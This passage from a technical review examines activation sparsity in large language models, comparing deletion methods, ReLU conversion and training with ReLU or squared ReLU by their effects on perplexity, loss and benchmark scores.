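In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues keep the deletions unchanged and add a correction. For a matrix W and an input S(x) with its small activations deleted, they compute W S(x) + Wα, where α is a learned vector that is the same for every token. They train only these vectors, usually to make the sparse model's predictions match the dense model's. Since Wα never changes, it adds almost no computation at run time. At 60% sparsity, the correction lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 11.62 to 9.63, compared with 6.75 for the dense model.

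The table gives average accuracy on six tasks. The teams used different tasks, so each row can be compared only with its own dense score. The corrected model in the fourth row learned its vectors from ordinary next-word prediction on Wikipedia text.

| Model and method | Measured by | Dense | 40% | 50% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TEAL | Liu and colleagues | 68.1 | 66.2 | 63.4 | – | 53.0 | – | – |
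| Llama-3-70B, TEAL | Liu and colleagues | 80.4 | 79.3 | 78.3 | – | 73.1 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B, TEAL on every token | Xu and colleagues | 73.6 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 61.9 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B, with correction | Xu and colleagues | 73.8 | 72.1 | 70.0 | 64.5 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B, uniform TopK | Hou and colleagues | 62.7 | – | – | – | – | 47.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, ActTail | Hou and colleagues | 62.7 | – | – | – | – | 49.6 | 41.1 |
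| Llama-2-13B, ActTail | Hou and colleagues | 65.9 | – | – | – | – | 56.2 | 44.8 |

Accuracy falls slowly up to about 50% sparsity and quickly beyond that. Random guessing on Hou and colleagues' six tasks would score about 37.5%, so at 80% sparsity Llama-2-7B has almost no measurable ability left under the uniform method and little under ActTail. The averages *ActTail* reports for the sparse models are higher than the averages of its individual task scores. For Llama-2-7B at 70% sparsity, it reports 58.1, but the task scores average 49.6.

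At 50% sparsity, recent methods have improved little on plain TEAL thresholds. Xu and colleagues compared their correction with *La RoSA* and three other recent methods on five tasks. The dense Llama-3-8B averaged 74.7%, and the five methods scored between 69.6% and 72.0%. Plain thresholds scored 70.6%, ahead of *La RoSA* at 69.8%. On Mistral-7B, plain thresholds scored 74.9%, about the same as the correction and better than the other four methods.

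In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues report higher sparsity, up to 70% with less than 5% loss in performance. They rank neurons by importance instead of activation size. The basic score is a neuron's activation times the gradient of the model's output with respect to that activation, which approximates how much the output would change without the neuron. Deleting neurons in one layer changes the scores in later layers, so they add a correction term. With 60% of Llama-3-8B's neurons and attention heads deleted, its answers to open-ended questions scored 21.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. Ranking by activation size gave 12.0, and the dense model scored 26.5.

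The "5%" here appears to mean BLEU points, since a drop from 26.5 to 21.7 is a loss of 18%. The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage. Song and colleagues found that deleting less than 20% of neurons, ranked by activation size, badly hurts Llama-3-8B on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Liu and colleagues deleted 50% of activations and lost 1.9 points on the same test. Song and colleagues ranked neurons by the activation function's output alone and removed whole attention heads, which may explain why their baseline did much worse.

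### Losses that average scores hide

Most of these averages come from multiple-choice tests, in which the model only has to rank a few given answers, so a small error often leaves the ranking unchanged. Liu and colleagues included one different kind of test, GSM8K, in which the model must work through school mathematics problems in writing. At 50% sparsity, Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score fell from 49.8% to 38.1%, a drop six times as large as on PIQA.

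Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity varies widely between tasks. For LLaDA it ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, to 83% on PIQA. Critical sparsity tended to be higher on tasks where a model scored well, but not reliably. An average over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to any one task. Translation seems especially fragile. Even with Song and colleagues' own ranking, deleting 10% of neurons lowered Qwen2.5-7B's BLEU score for German to English from 48.7 to 40.6, and deleting 30% lowered it to 13.8.

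Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sirius*, looked for a pattern in these differences and found that deletion did little harm when the answer was in the prompt, and much more when the model had to reason or recall facts. They kept half of the FFN neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing them for each token by the size of the gate. The model answered questions about a passage in its prompt as well as before, and its summaries were only slightly worse. But its score fell from 75.5% to 58.7% on GSM8K, from 56.0% to 45.7% on a programming test, and from 62.3% to 53.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

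Accuracy fell further under a less flexible rule, in which Zhou and colleagues chose one set of neurons for each prompt and kept it for the whole answer. GSM8K fell to 38.6%. With this rule, Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 50% sparsity did worse on GSM8K than the dense 8B model, despite using more than 40 billion parameters per token. Liu and colleagues' per-token thresholds lowered the 70B base model's GSM8K score by only three points at 50% sparsity, so the fixed set probably caused much of the larger drop.

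Long answers give errors more chances to spread. If deletion caused an unrecoverable mistake on one token in 100, a five-token answer would avoid such mistakes 95% of the time and a 300-token solution only 5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the 8B model's failures. Its reasoning usually followed the dense model's until a few wrong tokens made it diverge. Replacing 11% of its tokens with the dense model's choices restored its full accuracy, and replacing 6% recovered most of it.

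Results so far are mixed for reasoning models, which should be the hardest test because they write out thousands of tokens before answering. Szatkowski and colleagues found that deletion hurt the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B slightly less than the ordinary version on GSM8K. It hurt the reasoning version more on a version of MMLU, because its answers got longer and more of them ran past the length limit.

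Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, tested four reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. TEAL did well when a model handled one problem at a time. When several problems ran together and shared one set of active neurons, TEAL lost 58 to 68 points at a target sparsity of 50%. Much of this loss was a technical failure. Combining the activations of several problems shifted their distribution, so thresholds set in advance no longer deleted the intended share. Replacing the thresholds with TopK prevented much of the loss. Interpretability researchers can let each token have its own active neurons, so the single-problem result is more relevant to their work.

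### Why deletion overstates the cost of trained sparsity

In all these experiments, the model learned to use every activation and then lost some of them without a chance to adjust. A model trained with the same restriction could learn to manage without them. Let L(w, s) be the loss of a model with weights w when a fixed rule deletes a share s of its activations. Ordinary training produces weights w₀ that make L(w, 0) small, and a deletion experiment measures L(w₀, s). Training with deletion would search for the weights that make L(w, s) small. Since w₀ is one of the candidates, the best weights can't do worse:

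min over w of L(w, s) ≤ L(w₀, s)

The loss in quality from deleting activations is therefore an upper limit on the loss that sparsity requires, as long as the architecture and deletion rule stay the same. A particular training run might not find better weights, or might need extra compute to find them.

A little training helps. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with small activations deleted, using 30 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. They trained a number of parameters equal to only about 1% of the model's. At 50% sparsity, perplexity barely improved, from 6.67 to 6.62. At 70%, it fell from 13.4 to 9.9, which removed about 36% of the loss that deletion had added. Xu and colleagues' correction removed a similar share at 60% sparsity without changing any of the original weights.

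At 90% sparsity, the same fine-tuning reduced perplexity from about 414,000 to 4,600, which still leaves the model useless. Yet Nemotron-H-8B works even though about 93% of its FFN activations are exactly zero. It was trained with those zeros from the start, and they are only in its FFN layers, whereas TEAL deletes inputs throughout the model. The contrast suggests that the bound is very loose at high sparsity, so we can learn little from deletion experiments there about what a model trained to be sparse could do.

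The bound applies only to what a study measured. A critical sparsity of 74% on mostly multiple-choice questions does not limit how much performance a model could lose in mathematics or translation. Deletion studies can therefore overestimate the harm from sparsity because the model has no chance to adapt, and underestimate it because they test mostly easy tasks.

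## Converting finished models to ReLU

In ReLU conversion, which the papers call "relufication", engineers replace the activation function of a finished model with ReLU and then train the model further, usually on a few per cent of its original training data. Unlike deletion, this gives the model a chance to adapt to the activations it loses.

### The two stages

Mirzadeh and colleagues converted Falcon 7B, which has plain feed-forward layers with GELU, and Llama 7B, which has gated layers with SiLU. In the first stage, they replaced GELU or SiLU with ReLU and trained the models on 30 billion tokens of web text. In the second, they added ReLUs after the normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream before it enters each attention or feed-forward layer, and trained on 50 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

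| Model | FFN sparsity | Active count | Operations per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 18,000 | 6.6 billion | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, ReLU in the FFN | 94% | 1,100 | 4.1 billion | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, extra ReLUs added | 95% | 900 | 2.2 billion | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 11,000 | 6.6 billion | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, ReLU in the FFN | 62% | 4,200 | 4.8 billion | 67.1% |
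| Llama 7B, extra ReLUs added | 65% | 3,900 | 2.9 billion | 66.4% |

Replacing the FFN's activation function produced almost all of the FFN sparsity and lowered Falcon's score by 1.6 points and Llama's by 1.3. The extra ReLUs lowered the scores by another 0.4 and 0.7 points. They save a lot of computation but reduce the active count only slightly.

Some scores fell more than the averages did. When ReLU replaced GELU, Falcon's score on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 74.5% to 69.2%, while its score on trivia questions didn't change. An apparent loss on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, is probably a misprint. The paper lists 69.9% for the original Llama and 55.2% for the converted one, but the original's average is only correct if its HellaSwag score was about 56.3%.

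Engineers can accept a small loss of accuracy if the model needs much less computation to run. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added the extra ReLUs to OPT 6.7B, which already had ReLU in its FFN, and its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 58.6%. That was still more than two points above what they would expect from a smaller dense OPT model with the same computation per token. Interpretability researchers don't benefit from the reduced computation as such, so for them the natural comparison is a dense model of the same size.

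### Why Falcon became sparser than Llama

A converted layer's sparsity is the share of its pre-activations that fall below zero. Nearly all of them do in Falcon, but in Llama a considerable share lie above zero, and those neurons stay active. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that further training hardly changed the distribution in either model, so an engineer can predict a converted model's sparsity by measuring the original's pre-activations.

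Shvetsov and colleagues got similar results when they converted three small networks, none of them language models, from GELU to ReLU. In a ResNet image classifier, 58% of pre-activations were negative before conversion and 58% of activations were zero afterwards. For MaxViT-Tiny, another image model, the figures were 71% and 74%. After a single pass through the training data, accuracy was at most one point lower than before.

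It is less clear why Falcon and Llama have such different distributions to begin with. They differ in architecture, training data and activation function. The activation function probably accounts for some of the difference, because when Mirzadeh and colleagues trained the same small model from scratch with different activation functions, the distributions started out identical and gradually diverged.

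### Pushing the sparsity higher

If too many pre-activations are positive, one remedy is to raise the cut-off. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried a shifted ReLU, ReLU(z − b), which outputs zero for every pre-activation z below b. About 95% of Llama's pre-activations were below 1, so they set b to 1. A pre-activation of 1.5 then gives 0.5 instead of 1.5, so the model has to adapt to smaller values as well as extra zeros. They report that accuracy recovered to about the level of the ordinary ReLU version and that sparsity stayed high throughout training.

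Song, Han and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce this in *ProSparse*. They used a shift of 0.1, which gave the best scores for Llama-2 7B, and reached 69.6% sparsity, compared with 66.0% for ordinary ReLU. Their shift was ten times smaller, so this isn't an exact repeat, but their choice suggests that larger shifts hurt accuracy in their experiments.

Their own method, ProSparse, adds a penalty on large activations to the training loss:

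total loss = prediction loss + λ Σₗ ‖hₗ‖₁

Here hₗ is the vector of neuron values in layer l, and ‖hₗ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Every active neuron raises the loss in proportion to its activation, so training tends to push neurons to zero unless they improve the predictions enough to offset the increase. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B with λ at zero for the first 10.5 billion tokens, then raised it in smooth steps to 0.2. At the end they set every gate value below 0.01 to zero, which increased sparsity by about one percentage point. The final model was 89.32% sparse after 34.6 billion tokens.

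Raising the penalty gradually does less harm than applying it at full strength. With λ fixed at 0.1 after the switch to ReLU, the model reached a similar sparsity of 88.62%, but its average score was 36.34, compared with 38.46 for the gradual version. With λ fixed at 0.5, sparsity rose to 93.15% and the score fell to 33.86. The researchers also fitted a formula for the sparsity that a given final penalty produces in the 7B model:

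sparsity (%) ≈ 100 − exp(3.49 − 1.76 λ^0.30)

This formula gives about 79% sparsity at a λ of 0.01 and about 89% at a λ of 0.2, so halving the number of active neurons requires a penalty 20 times as strong.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, changed the gated layer itself. Ordinary conversion applies ReLU only to the gate, and they found that this left Llama-2 7B 67% sparse. Their function, dReLU, applies ReLU to the up-projection too:

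h = max(0, gate) × max(0, up)

With dReLU, a neuron is active only if its gate and up-projection values are both positive. If half of the up-projection values were positive, independently of the gate, sparsity would rise from 67% to about 83%. Mistral 7B reached 90% after 150 billion tokens. dReLU also simplifies what each neuron does, because a neuron can only add its output weights to the residual stream. In an ordinary gated layer, it can add or subtract them, depending on the sign of the up-projection.

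The two teams used different benchmarks, so each row can be compared only with its own original score.

| Model and method | Further training | FFN sparsity | Active count | Original score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, ProSparse | 34.6B tokens | 89.3% | 1,200 | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-2 13B, ProSparse | 134B tokens | 88.8% | 1,500 | 44.1 | 44.9 |
| Mistral 7B, dReLU | 150B tokens | 90% | 1,400 | 61.8 | 63.7 |

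The original Mistral score is the average of its six task scores, because the 61.57 printed in the paper doesn't match them. The ProSparse neuron counts depend heavily on the text. The 7B model was 98.3% sparse on a set of multiple-choice questions (about 180 active neurons per layer) but 84.3% sparse on Wikipedia (about 1,700). The table's average comes from a mixture that includes many formatted questions and instructions, so it understates how many neurons the model uses on ordinary prose.

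### How new training data raises the scores

All three converted models scored higher than the originals, but replacing SiLU with ReLU probably did not improve them. The converted models also had more training, on data the researchers chose.

The *ProSparse* results show how much the choice of training data matters. An earlier project had converted Llama-2 7B by replacing SiLU with ReLU, without a sparsity penalty, and that model scored 37.62 on the *ProSparse* benchmarks. Song, Han and colleagues did the same conversion with their own data, which included code and several large sets of questions and instructions. Their model scored 41.40 with nearly the same sparsity.

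At 7B, going from the original to an ordinary ReLU model trained on the new data raised the score from 37.96 to 41.40. Raising the sparsity from 66% to 89% then lowered it to 38.46. Comparing the sparser model only with the original misses this 2.9-point drop, because its score is still 0.5 points above the original's.

Scores on individual tasks also suggest that the data was responsible. On TyDi QA, which tests answering questions about a passage, the score rose from 36.8 to 59.8 after the ProSparse conversion. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 76.0 to 62.5. Without TyDi QA, the overall average would have fallen from 39.8 to 38.7.

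The gain in *Turbo Sparse* comes almost entirely from school mathematics. After the main training, the researchers fine-tuned their models on data that included mathematical word problems. Mistral's score on GSM8K then rose from 40.2 to 50.8, while its average on the other five tests went from 66.1 to 66.2. Roughly matching the original on those five tests is impressive at 90% sparsity, but an unconverted Mistral might have improved with the same 150 billion tokens of training.

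### Comparisons with an unconverted control

To separate any performance lost in conversion from the effect of the training data, researchers need a control copy of the original model that gets the same further training but keeps its activation function. Neither *ProSparse* nor *Turbo Sparse* reports such a control for its main results.

Mirzadeh and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison in a separate test on MMLU. They fine-tuned Falcon with SiLU, GELU and ReLU, and it scored 26.4%, 27.7% and 27.9%. GELU is Falcon's original function, so that version serves as a control. But MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A model this close to chance has little accuracy to lose, so the test could hardly have detected any harm from ReLU. In their main comparison, the ReLU versions had further training and the originals did not. This matters less for Falcon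 than for most models because the additional training text came from RefinedWeb, a dataset built for Falcon.

In *Q-Sparse*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a proper control. They trained several versions of Mistral 7B, including an unconverted one, on the same 40 billion tokens of educational web text and tested them on five tasks. The unconverted model averaged 64.6%. The version with ReLU in the FFN and after the normalization layers averaged 60.8% at 79% FFN sparsity, and the dReLU version averaged 61.0% at 86%. Conversion therefore lowered the average score by 3.8 and 3.6 points, much more than the earlier comparisons suggest.

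These figures may be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method based on TopK, and they implemented the ReLU conversions themselves. Their ReLUs after the normalization layers set only 10–12% of values to zero, compared with 51–67% in Mirzadeh and colleagues' Llama. They also used about a quarter as many tokens as *Turbo Sparse*.

Their experiment also shows that training on new data can lower scores as well as raise them. Song, Xie and colleagues measured an average of 66.1% for the original Mistral on the same five tasks. If the two teams' tests are comparable, further training lowered even the unconverted model's average by 1.5 points. The ReLU conversion would then have appeared to lower the average by 5.3 points instead of 3.8 if the converted model had been compared with the original.

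A more recent experiment measured loss instead of accuracy. In *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained models that switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training steps. Before the switch, training applied SiLU to each negative pre-activation with a probability of 30% or 50% and ReLU otherwise, so the models had already had some exposure to ReLU. The control used SiLU throughout, with the same data and the same total number of tokens.

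With 3 billion parameters and 80 billion training tokens, the control had a loss of 1.974 nats on held-out text. The four versions that switched to ReLU ended between 1.992 and 2.002. By the quick scaling-law conversion, which tends to underestimate the difference at losses this low, this gap is equivalent to training the dense model with 1.2 to 1.3 times less compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap was about the same, 0.016 to 0.026 nats. A 3-billion-parameter model that used ReLU from the start had a higher loss of 2.043.

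Lomeli and colleagues report that the share of zeros can exceed 90%, depending on the setting. They provide the cleanest measurement of how much performance a model loses by switching to ReLU, but they planned the switch before training began rather than converting an ordinary finished model. They also say that switching late produces good ReLU models only when combined with the random mixing. Converting an existing SiLU model will probably lose more performance unless the model is then trained for much longer.

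### Whether longer training closes the gap

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the accuracy drops in their table may come partly from the short further training, not only from ReLU, and that more training would narrow the gap. Accuracy did recover quickly during the 30 billion tokens, but they stopped there, so their experiment can't show whether the rest of the gap would disappear.

In *ProSparse*, an ordinary ReLU conversion of Llama-2 7B scored 41.40 after training on 34.6 billion tokens and 41.52 after 89.1 billion, while its sparsity fell slightly, from 66.0% to 64.9%. The version with the growing penalty improved much more, from 38.46 to 40.67, with sparsity still at 88%. Song, Han and colleagues attribute this to a smoother increase in the penalty, which the longer run allowed. After the longer run, the model with 88% sparsity scored less than one point below the ordinary conversion,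 compared with 2.9 points below it after the shorter run.

Longer training can therefore recover most of the quality lost to a high penalty. It is less clear whether it closes the gap between ReLU and SiLU, because a SiLU model would also improve with the extra tokens. When a converted model catches up with the original checkpoint, it has had more training than that checkpoint. To show that the gap closes, researchers would need to train converted and unconverted copies side by side for increasing lengths of time, which none of these teams did.

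### Conversions that keep the original activation function

Some researchers have found that they can make a finished model sparse without ReLU. Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, trained GPT-2 and Gemma 2B on about a billion tokens each with a different penalty:

(Σᵢ |aᵢ|)² / Σᵢ aᵢ²

If k neurons have equal activations and the others are zero, this penalty equals k, so it works as a smooth version of the active count. Unlike with the *ProSparse* penalty, the model can't reduce it just by shrinking all activations by the same factor. For GPT-2 with GELU, the researchers applied it only to pre-activations above −10, which pushes most neurons far into the range where GELU's output is practically zero. They then grouped the neurons into blocks and skipped the blocks that contributed least. The penalised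 GELU model did about as well as a penalised ReLU model, while a GELU model trained without the penalty became useless when many blocks were skipped. This suggests that training the model to use few neurons matters more than the exact zeros that ReLU provides.

The newest conversions take a similar approach with larger models. *SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) keeps SiLU in three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each token, it keeps only the neurons with the largest gate values, and all the weights are trained under this limit. After about 30 billion tokens, the models were 75–85% sparse and scored 0.2 to 2.7 points below the originals on eight commonsense tests. At this sparsity, the 8B model has about 2,200 to 3,600 active neurons per layer. When Yin and Li applied the limit to a frozen 3B model at 85% sparsity, choosing neurons by the gate scored 9.8 points worse than choosing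 them by the up-projection. After 10 billion tokens of training, choosing by the gate scored 1.5 points better. The rule that works best on a frozen model may therefore not work best after training.

The 0.2 to 2.7 points have the same weakness as the earlier scores, since they are relative to original checkpoints that had no further training. The eight tests are also of the kind that deletion affects least. The low end of the range is therefore weak evidence that 75% sparsity barely reduces performance.

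## Training from scratch with ReLU and squared ReLU

A converted model starts from weights trained for a different activation function, so some of its quality loss comes from the switch itself. Researchers can avoid this by training two models from scratch that differ only in their activation function. Comparing them shows how much quality is lost by choosing a function that outputs exact zeros.

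### ReLU in plain layers

Mirzadeh and colleagues made this comparison with OPT 1.3B, which has plain feed-forward layers. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of web text, separately with ReLU, GELU, SiLU and z · sigmoid(8z), which lies between SiLU and ReLU. The models' task scores were very similar, and they concluded that smooth functions improve performance negligibly, if at all. They conceded that GELU and SiLU sometimes scored slightly higher, and that ReLU might need slightly longer training to catch up.

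*Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss from using ReLU in this experiment at about 2% of the average score on three tasks, with 93% of activations at zero. OPT 1.3B has 8,192 neurons per layer, so about 570 in each layer would be active for each token.

An earlier comparison at Google also found little difference between ReLU and GELU. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) reports results for plain transformers with 110 million parameters, trained for a million steps. On web text, perplexity was 19.82 with ReLU and 19.58 with GELU, a difference in loss of 0.012 nats. On books, it was 15.83 with ReLU and 15.84 with GELU.

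Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that scaling laws predict such small gaps, because the performance of large models depends mainly on compute and data, not architectural details. But an architectural change can still shift the whole loss curve. If ReLU needs longer training to reach the same score, the extra training makes up for its lower quality, and researchers would have to measure the amount to know whether it is negligible.

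### ReLU in gated layers

Most current models have gated layers, so a researcher planning a new model needs to know how ReLU affects the quality of models with such layers. You et al. tested this with Gemma-2 2B, a Google model whose gated layers have 9,216 neurons each and use GELU. They replaced GELU with ReLU, squared ReLU, or TopK followed by GELU. Because training is expensive, they trained each version, and the standard model, on about 330 billion tokens, a sixth of Gemma-2's full training but more than three times as many as the OPT models had.

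You et al. described the quality loss from both ReLU and TopK as large. They objected to squared ReLU because it didn't reduce computation enough. They were presenting a rival architecture, so they had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of these alternatives.

Three other teams compared ReLU with SiLU in gated layers. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web text. Lomeli and colleagues trained models of two sizes on a mixture of text and code, as baselines for their switching method. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, compared four kinds of layer in models with 1.3 billion parameters, including gated layers with ReLU and with SiLU.

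The table shows how much worse ReLU did than the smooth function in each study. The compute column uses the quick conversion.

| Measured by | Layers | Parameters and tokens | Rise in loss (nats) | Equivalent cut in compute | Fall in average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So and colleagues, web text | Plain | 110M, 65B | 0.012 | 1.1× | – |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Plain | 1.3B, 100B | – | – | about 2% |
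| Zhang and colleagues | Gated | 1.3B, 100B | – | – | 0.2% |
| Cetin and colleagues | Gated | 1.5B, 30B | 0.015 | 1.1× | 1.5% |
| Lomeli and colleagues | Gated | 1.5B, 47B | 0.039 | 1.4× | 2.9% |
| Lomeli and colleagues | Gated | 3B, 80B | 0.069 | 2.0× | 5.6% |

Lomeli and colleagues' result is unlikely to be noise. Their ReLU models scored below the SiLU models on all 12 tasks at both sizes, and even the smaller loss gap is several times the variation Shazeer found between repeated runs. The compute figure for the 3-billion-parameter model may be too low, because with the Chinchilla exponent and floor, the same gap would be equivalent to a fourfold cut in compute. But that floor comes from different data, and code is more predictable than prose, so the true figure could well be lower than four.

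Cetin and colleagues' gated model and Lomeli and colleagues' smaller one are about the same size, yet one gap is 2.6 times the other. The two teams used different data and learning rates. Lomeli and colleagues also put about 77% of their model's parameters in its feed-forward layers, compared with about 63% in Cetin and colleagues' model, which gives the activation function more influence. None of these differences obviously explains the whole discrepancy.

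### Why the OPT and Gemma-2 results seem to disagree

One reason is that Mirzadeh and colleagues compared plain ReLU layers with plain GELU and SiLU layers, which are not the strongest baselines available. Zhang and colleagues also compared plain ReLU with SwiGLU, and ReLU did worse than SwiGLU throughout training. Plain ReLU was the only one of their four versions that didn't score within 1% of the best, which was their threshold for counting models as equally good. Part of this gap comes from the lack of gating, so zero activations don't explain all of it.

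Gating doesn't always help a ReLU model. Cetin and colleagues trained plain and gated ReLU models with the same number of parameters, and the plain one scored 46.6% and the gated one 46.4%. This is encouraging for interpretability, because a plain neuron has only one set of input weights to explain.

The studies also measured quality differently. Mirzadeh and colleagues used task scores, which are noisy. If a model gets half the answers right on a 1,000-question test, the standard error of its score is about 1.6 percentage points. The training loss that You and colleagues used to judge the modified Gemma-2 models averages over a huge number of tokens, so it can reveal much smaller differences.

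The studies that report both task accuracy and loss allow a rough conversion between the two. In Cetin and colleagues' model and both of Lomeli and colleagues' models, loss rose by 0.02 to 0.03 nats for each percentage point of accuracy lost. The original OPT 1.3B scores about 50% on tasks like those in the comparison, so a 2% relative fall is about one point. At a loss of 2.5 nats, a rise of 0.025 would be equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.2. A difference that is barely visible in task scores can therefore be clearly measurable in loss, and a team that pays for large training runs may consider it large.

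You et al. treat small loss gaps more leniently in their own model than in the ReLU version. Their model's training loss is slightly higher than Gemma-2's, but they argue that this makes no substantial difference to task scores. They judged the ReLU version by its training loss alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much worse it would have done on tasks.

The shortened training is another complication, because a gap measured a sixth of the way through a run might shrink or grow by the end. The available evidence doesn't suggest that longer training reliably closes it. In Lomeli and colleagues' experiments, the gap was larger for the bigger model, which was also trained on more data. When You and colleagues applied TopK to both the FFN and attention layers of Gemma-2, the gap was still widening when the test ended at 80,000 of about 500,000 steps. But two model sizes are too few to establish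 a trend, and TopK may behave differently from ReLU.

### Training with SiLU and running with ReLU

Lomeli and colleagues also found which part of SiLU gives it the advantage by building hybrids that use either SiLU or ReLU for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. The table shows the loss on held-out text. The last row gives the best of the four versions that mixed SiLU and ReLU at random before switching to ReLU for the last 5% of training steps.

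| Negative inputs | Positive inputs | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| SiLU | ReLU | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| ReLU | SiLU | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| ReLU | ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| Random mixture, then ReLU | SiLU, then ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 |

Using SiLU only for negative inputs removes more than 90% of the gap between ReLU and SiLU, while using it only for positive inputs removes 14% to 26%. SiLU's advantage thus comes mostly from the range where ReLU outputs zero, so at first it seems that getting exact zeros means giving up most of that advantage.

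One possible explanation is that the model depends on the small negative values that SiLU outputs, in which case replacing them with zeros would always hurt. Another is that it needs them only during training. An inactive ReLU neuron gets no gradient, so one that is inactive on every token stops learning. SiLU has a nonzero slope for negative inputs, so its neurons can keep learning.

The random mixture helps separate these explanations. The finished model uses ReLU and outputs exact zeros, but during most of its training the inactive neurons still received gradients some of the time. It closes about 60% of the gap at 1.5 billion parameters and 74% at 3 billion. At least that much of the gap must therefore come from how the models were trained, not from the zeros themselves. The remaining 0.016 to 0.018 nats could have either cause, and a better training method might reduce them.

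By the time training switches to ReLU, the learning rate has fallen to about a sixtieth of its peak. The loss jumps at the switch and then recovers quickly. Lomeli and colleagues tried different lengths for this final phase in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that mixed the functions equally. Without a ReLU phase, the model had a loss of 2.530 when run with ReLU. Using ReLU for the last 5% of training lowered the loss to 2.144, but using it for the last 20% gave 2.155, close to the 2.161 of a model trained with ReLU throughout.

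The best switched models averaged 45.1% and 50.9% on the 12 tasks, slightly below the 45.4% and 51.5% for SiLU, although Lomeli and colleagues describe them as on par with SiLU or slightly better. Models trained with ReLU from the start scored much further below SiLU, averaging 44.1% and 48.6%.

### How an automated search found squared ReLU

Another way to reduce the penalty for sparsity is to keep ReLU's zeros and change what happens to positive inputs, as squared ReLU does. Its discoverers weren't looking for sparsity. In *Primer*, So and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find transformers that learn more from a fixed amount of training compute. They described each model as a list of basic operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking a maximum. Starting from copies of a standard transformer, the search made random changes, trained the resulting models briefly, and kept those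 with the lowest perplexity. It tried about 25,000 candidates.

The most effective change So and colleagues found was squaring the output of ReLU. They tested it by itself in Synthesizer, a transformer variant with a simplified form of attention. Perplexity fell from 19.57 to 18.83, which is a 0.039-nat reduction in loss. That is about three times the improvement from replacing ReLU with GELU in their ordinary transformer on the same dataset.

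The model with squared ReLU matched the baseline's final perplexity with about half as much training. The quick conversion suggests a smaller reduction, by a factor of 1.3. The figures differ because So and colleagues kept the model size fixed, and a fixed-size model improves more and more slowly as training continues. Matching a given improvement by training longer therefore takes more compute than it would if the model were also made larger.

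So and colleagues suggest that squared ReLU works well because it resembles a gated layer. A gated neuron with a ReLU gate computes

max(0, g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are its two sets of input weights. If both sets are the same, this becomes

max(0, g · x) × (g · x) = max(0, g · x)²

because both sides are zero when g · x is negative. A squared-ReLU neuron is therefore a gated neuron that uses one set of weights twice. It keeps the multiplication but doesn't need the extra weight matrix. It is also simpler to interpret, since its output depends on the input in only one direction and is never negative.

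*Primer* reports that squared ReLU beat SwiGLU and other gated layers in language models trained on web text. The paper's headline result, a 4.2-fold saving in training compute, comes from the full Primer model, which also adds convolutions to its attention layers, so it doesn't measure the effect of squaring alone. Among models trained to fill in missing text, Primer only matched a transformer with SwiGLU layers.

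### Squared ReLU against SwiGLU

*ReLU² Wins* provides a more direct test at a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues trained their four 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, keeping parameter counts and all other settings equal. The squared-ReLU model was slightly behind the gated models in the middle of training but improved markedly near the end and finished with scores close to SwiGLU's, so a comparison that stopped early could have underestimated it.

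The researchers then removed the neurons that contributed least to each layer's output. With 95% of neurons removed, the relative error in the layer's output was about 0.2 for squared ReLU and nearly twice that for ReLU, whether the ReLU layers were plain or gated. With nearly 90% removed, the squared-ReLU model's performance fell by less than 0.1%.

This seems to conflict with the Gemma-2 experiment, where You and colleagues found that squared ReLU saved too little computation. The Gemma-2 versions had layers of the same shape, so a smaller saving probably means that more neurons had nonzero values. But a nonzero neuron can still contribute almost nothing. Squaring shrinks small activations relative to large ones, so it concentrates the output in fewer neurons without creating new zeros. A model with squared ReLU can therefore have few exact zeros but become very sparse once negligible neurons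 are removed, which fits the many small positive values that Peng and colleagues saw.

The architectures also differed. You et al. put squared ReLU into Gemma-2's gated layers, which multiply the squared gate by the up-projection. Zhang et al. used it in plain layers, as *Primer* recommends. The Gemma-2 result is therefore weak evidence about how sparse a plain squared-ReLU model would be.

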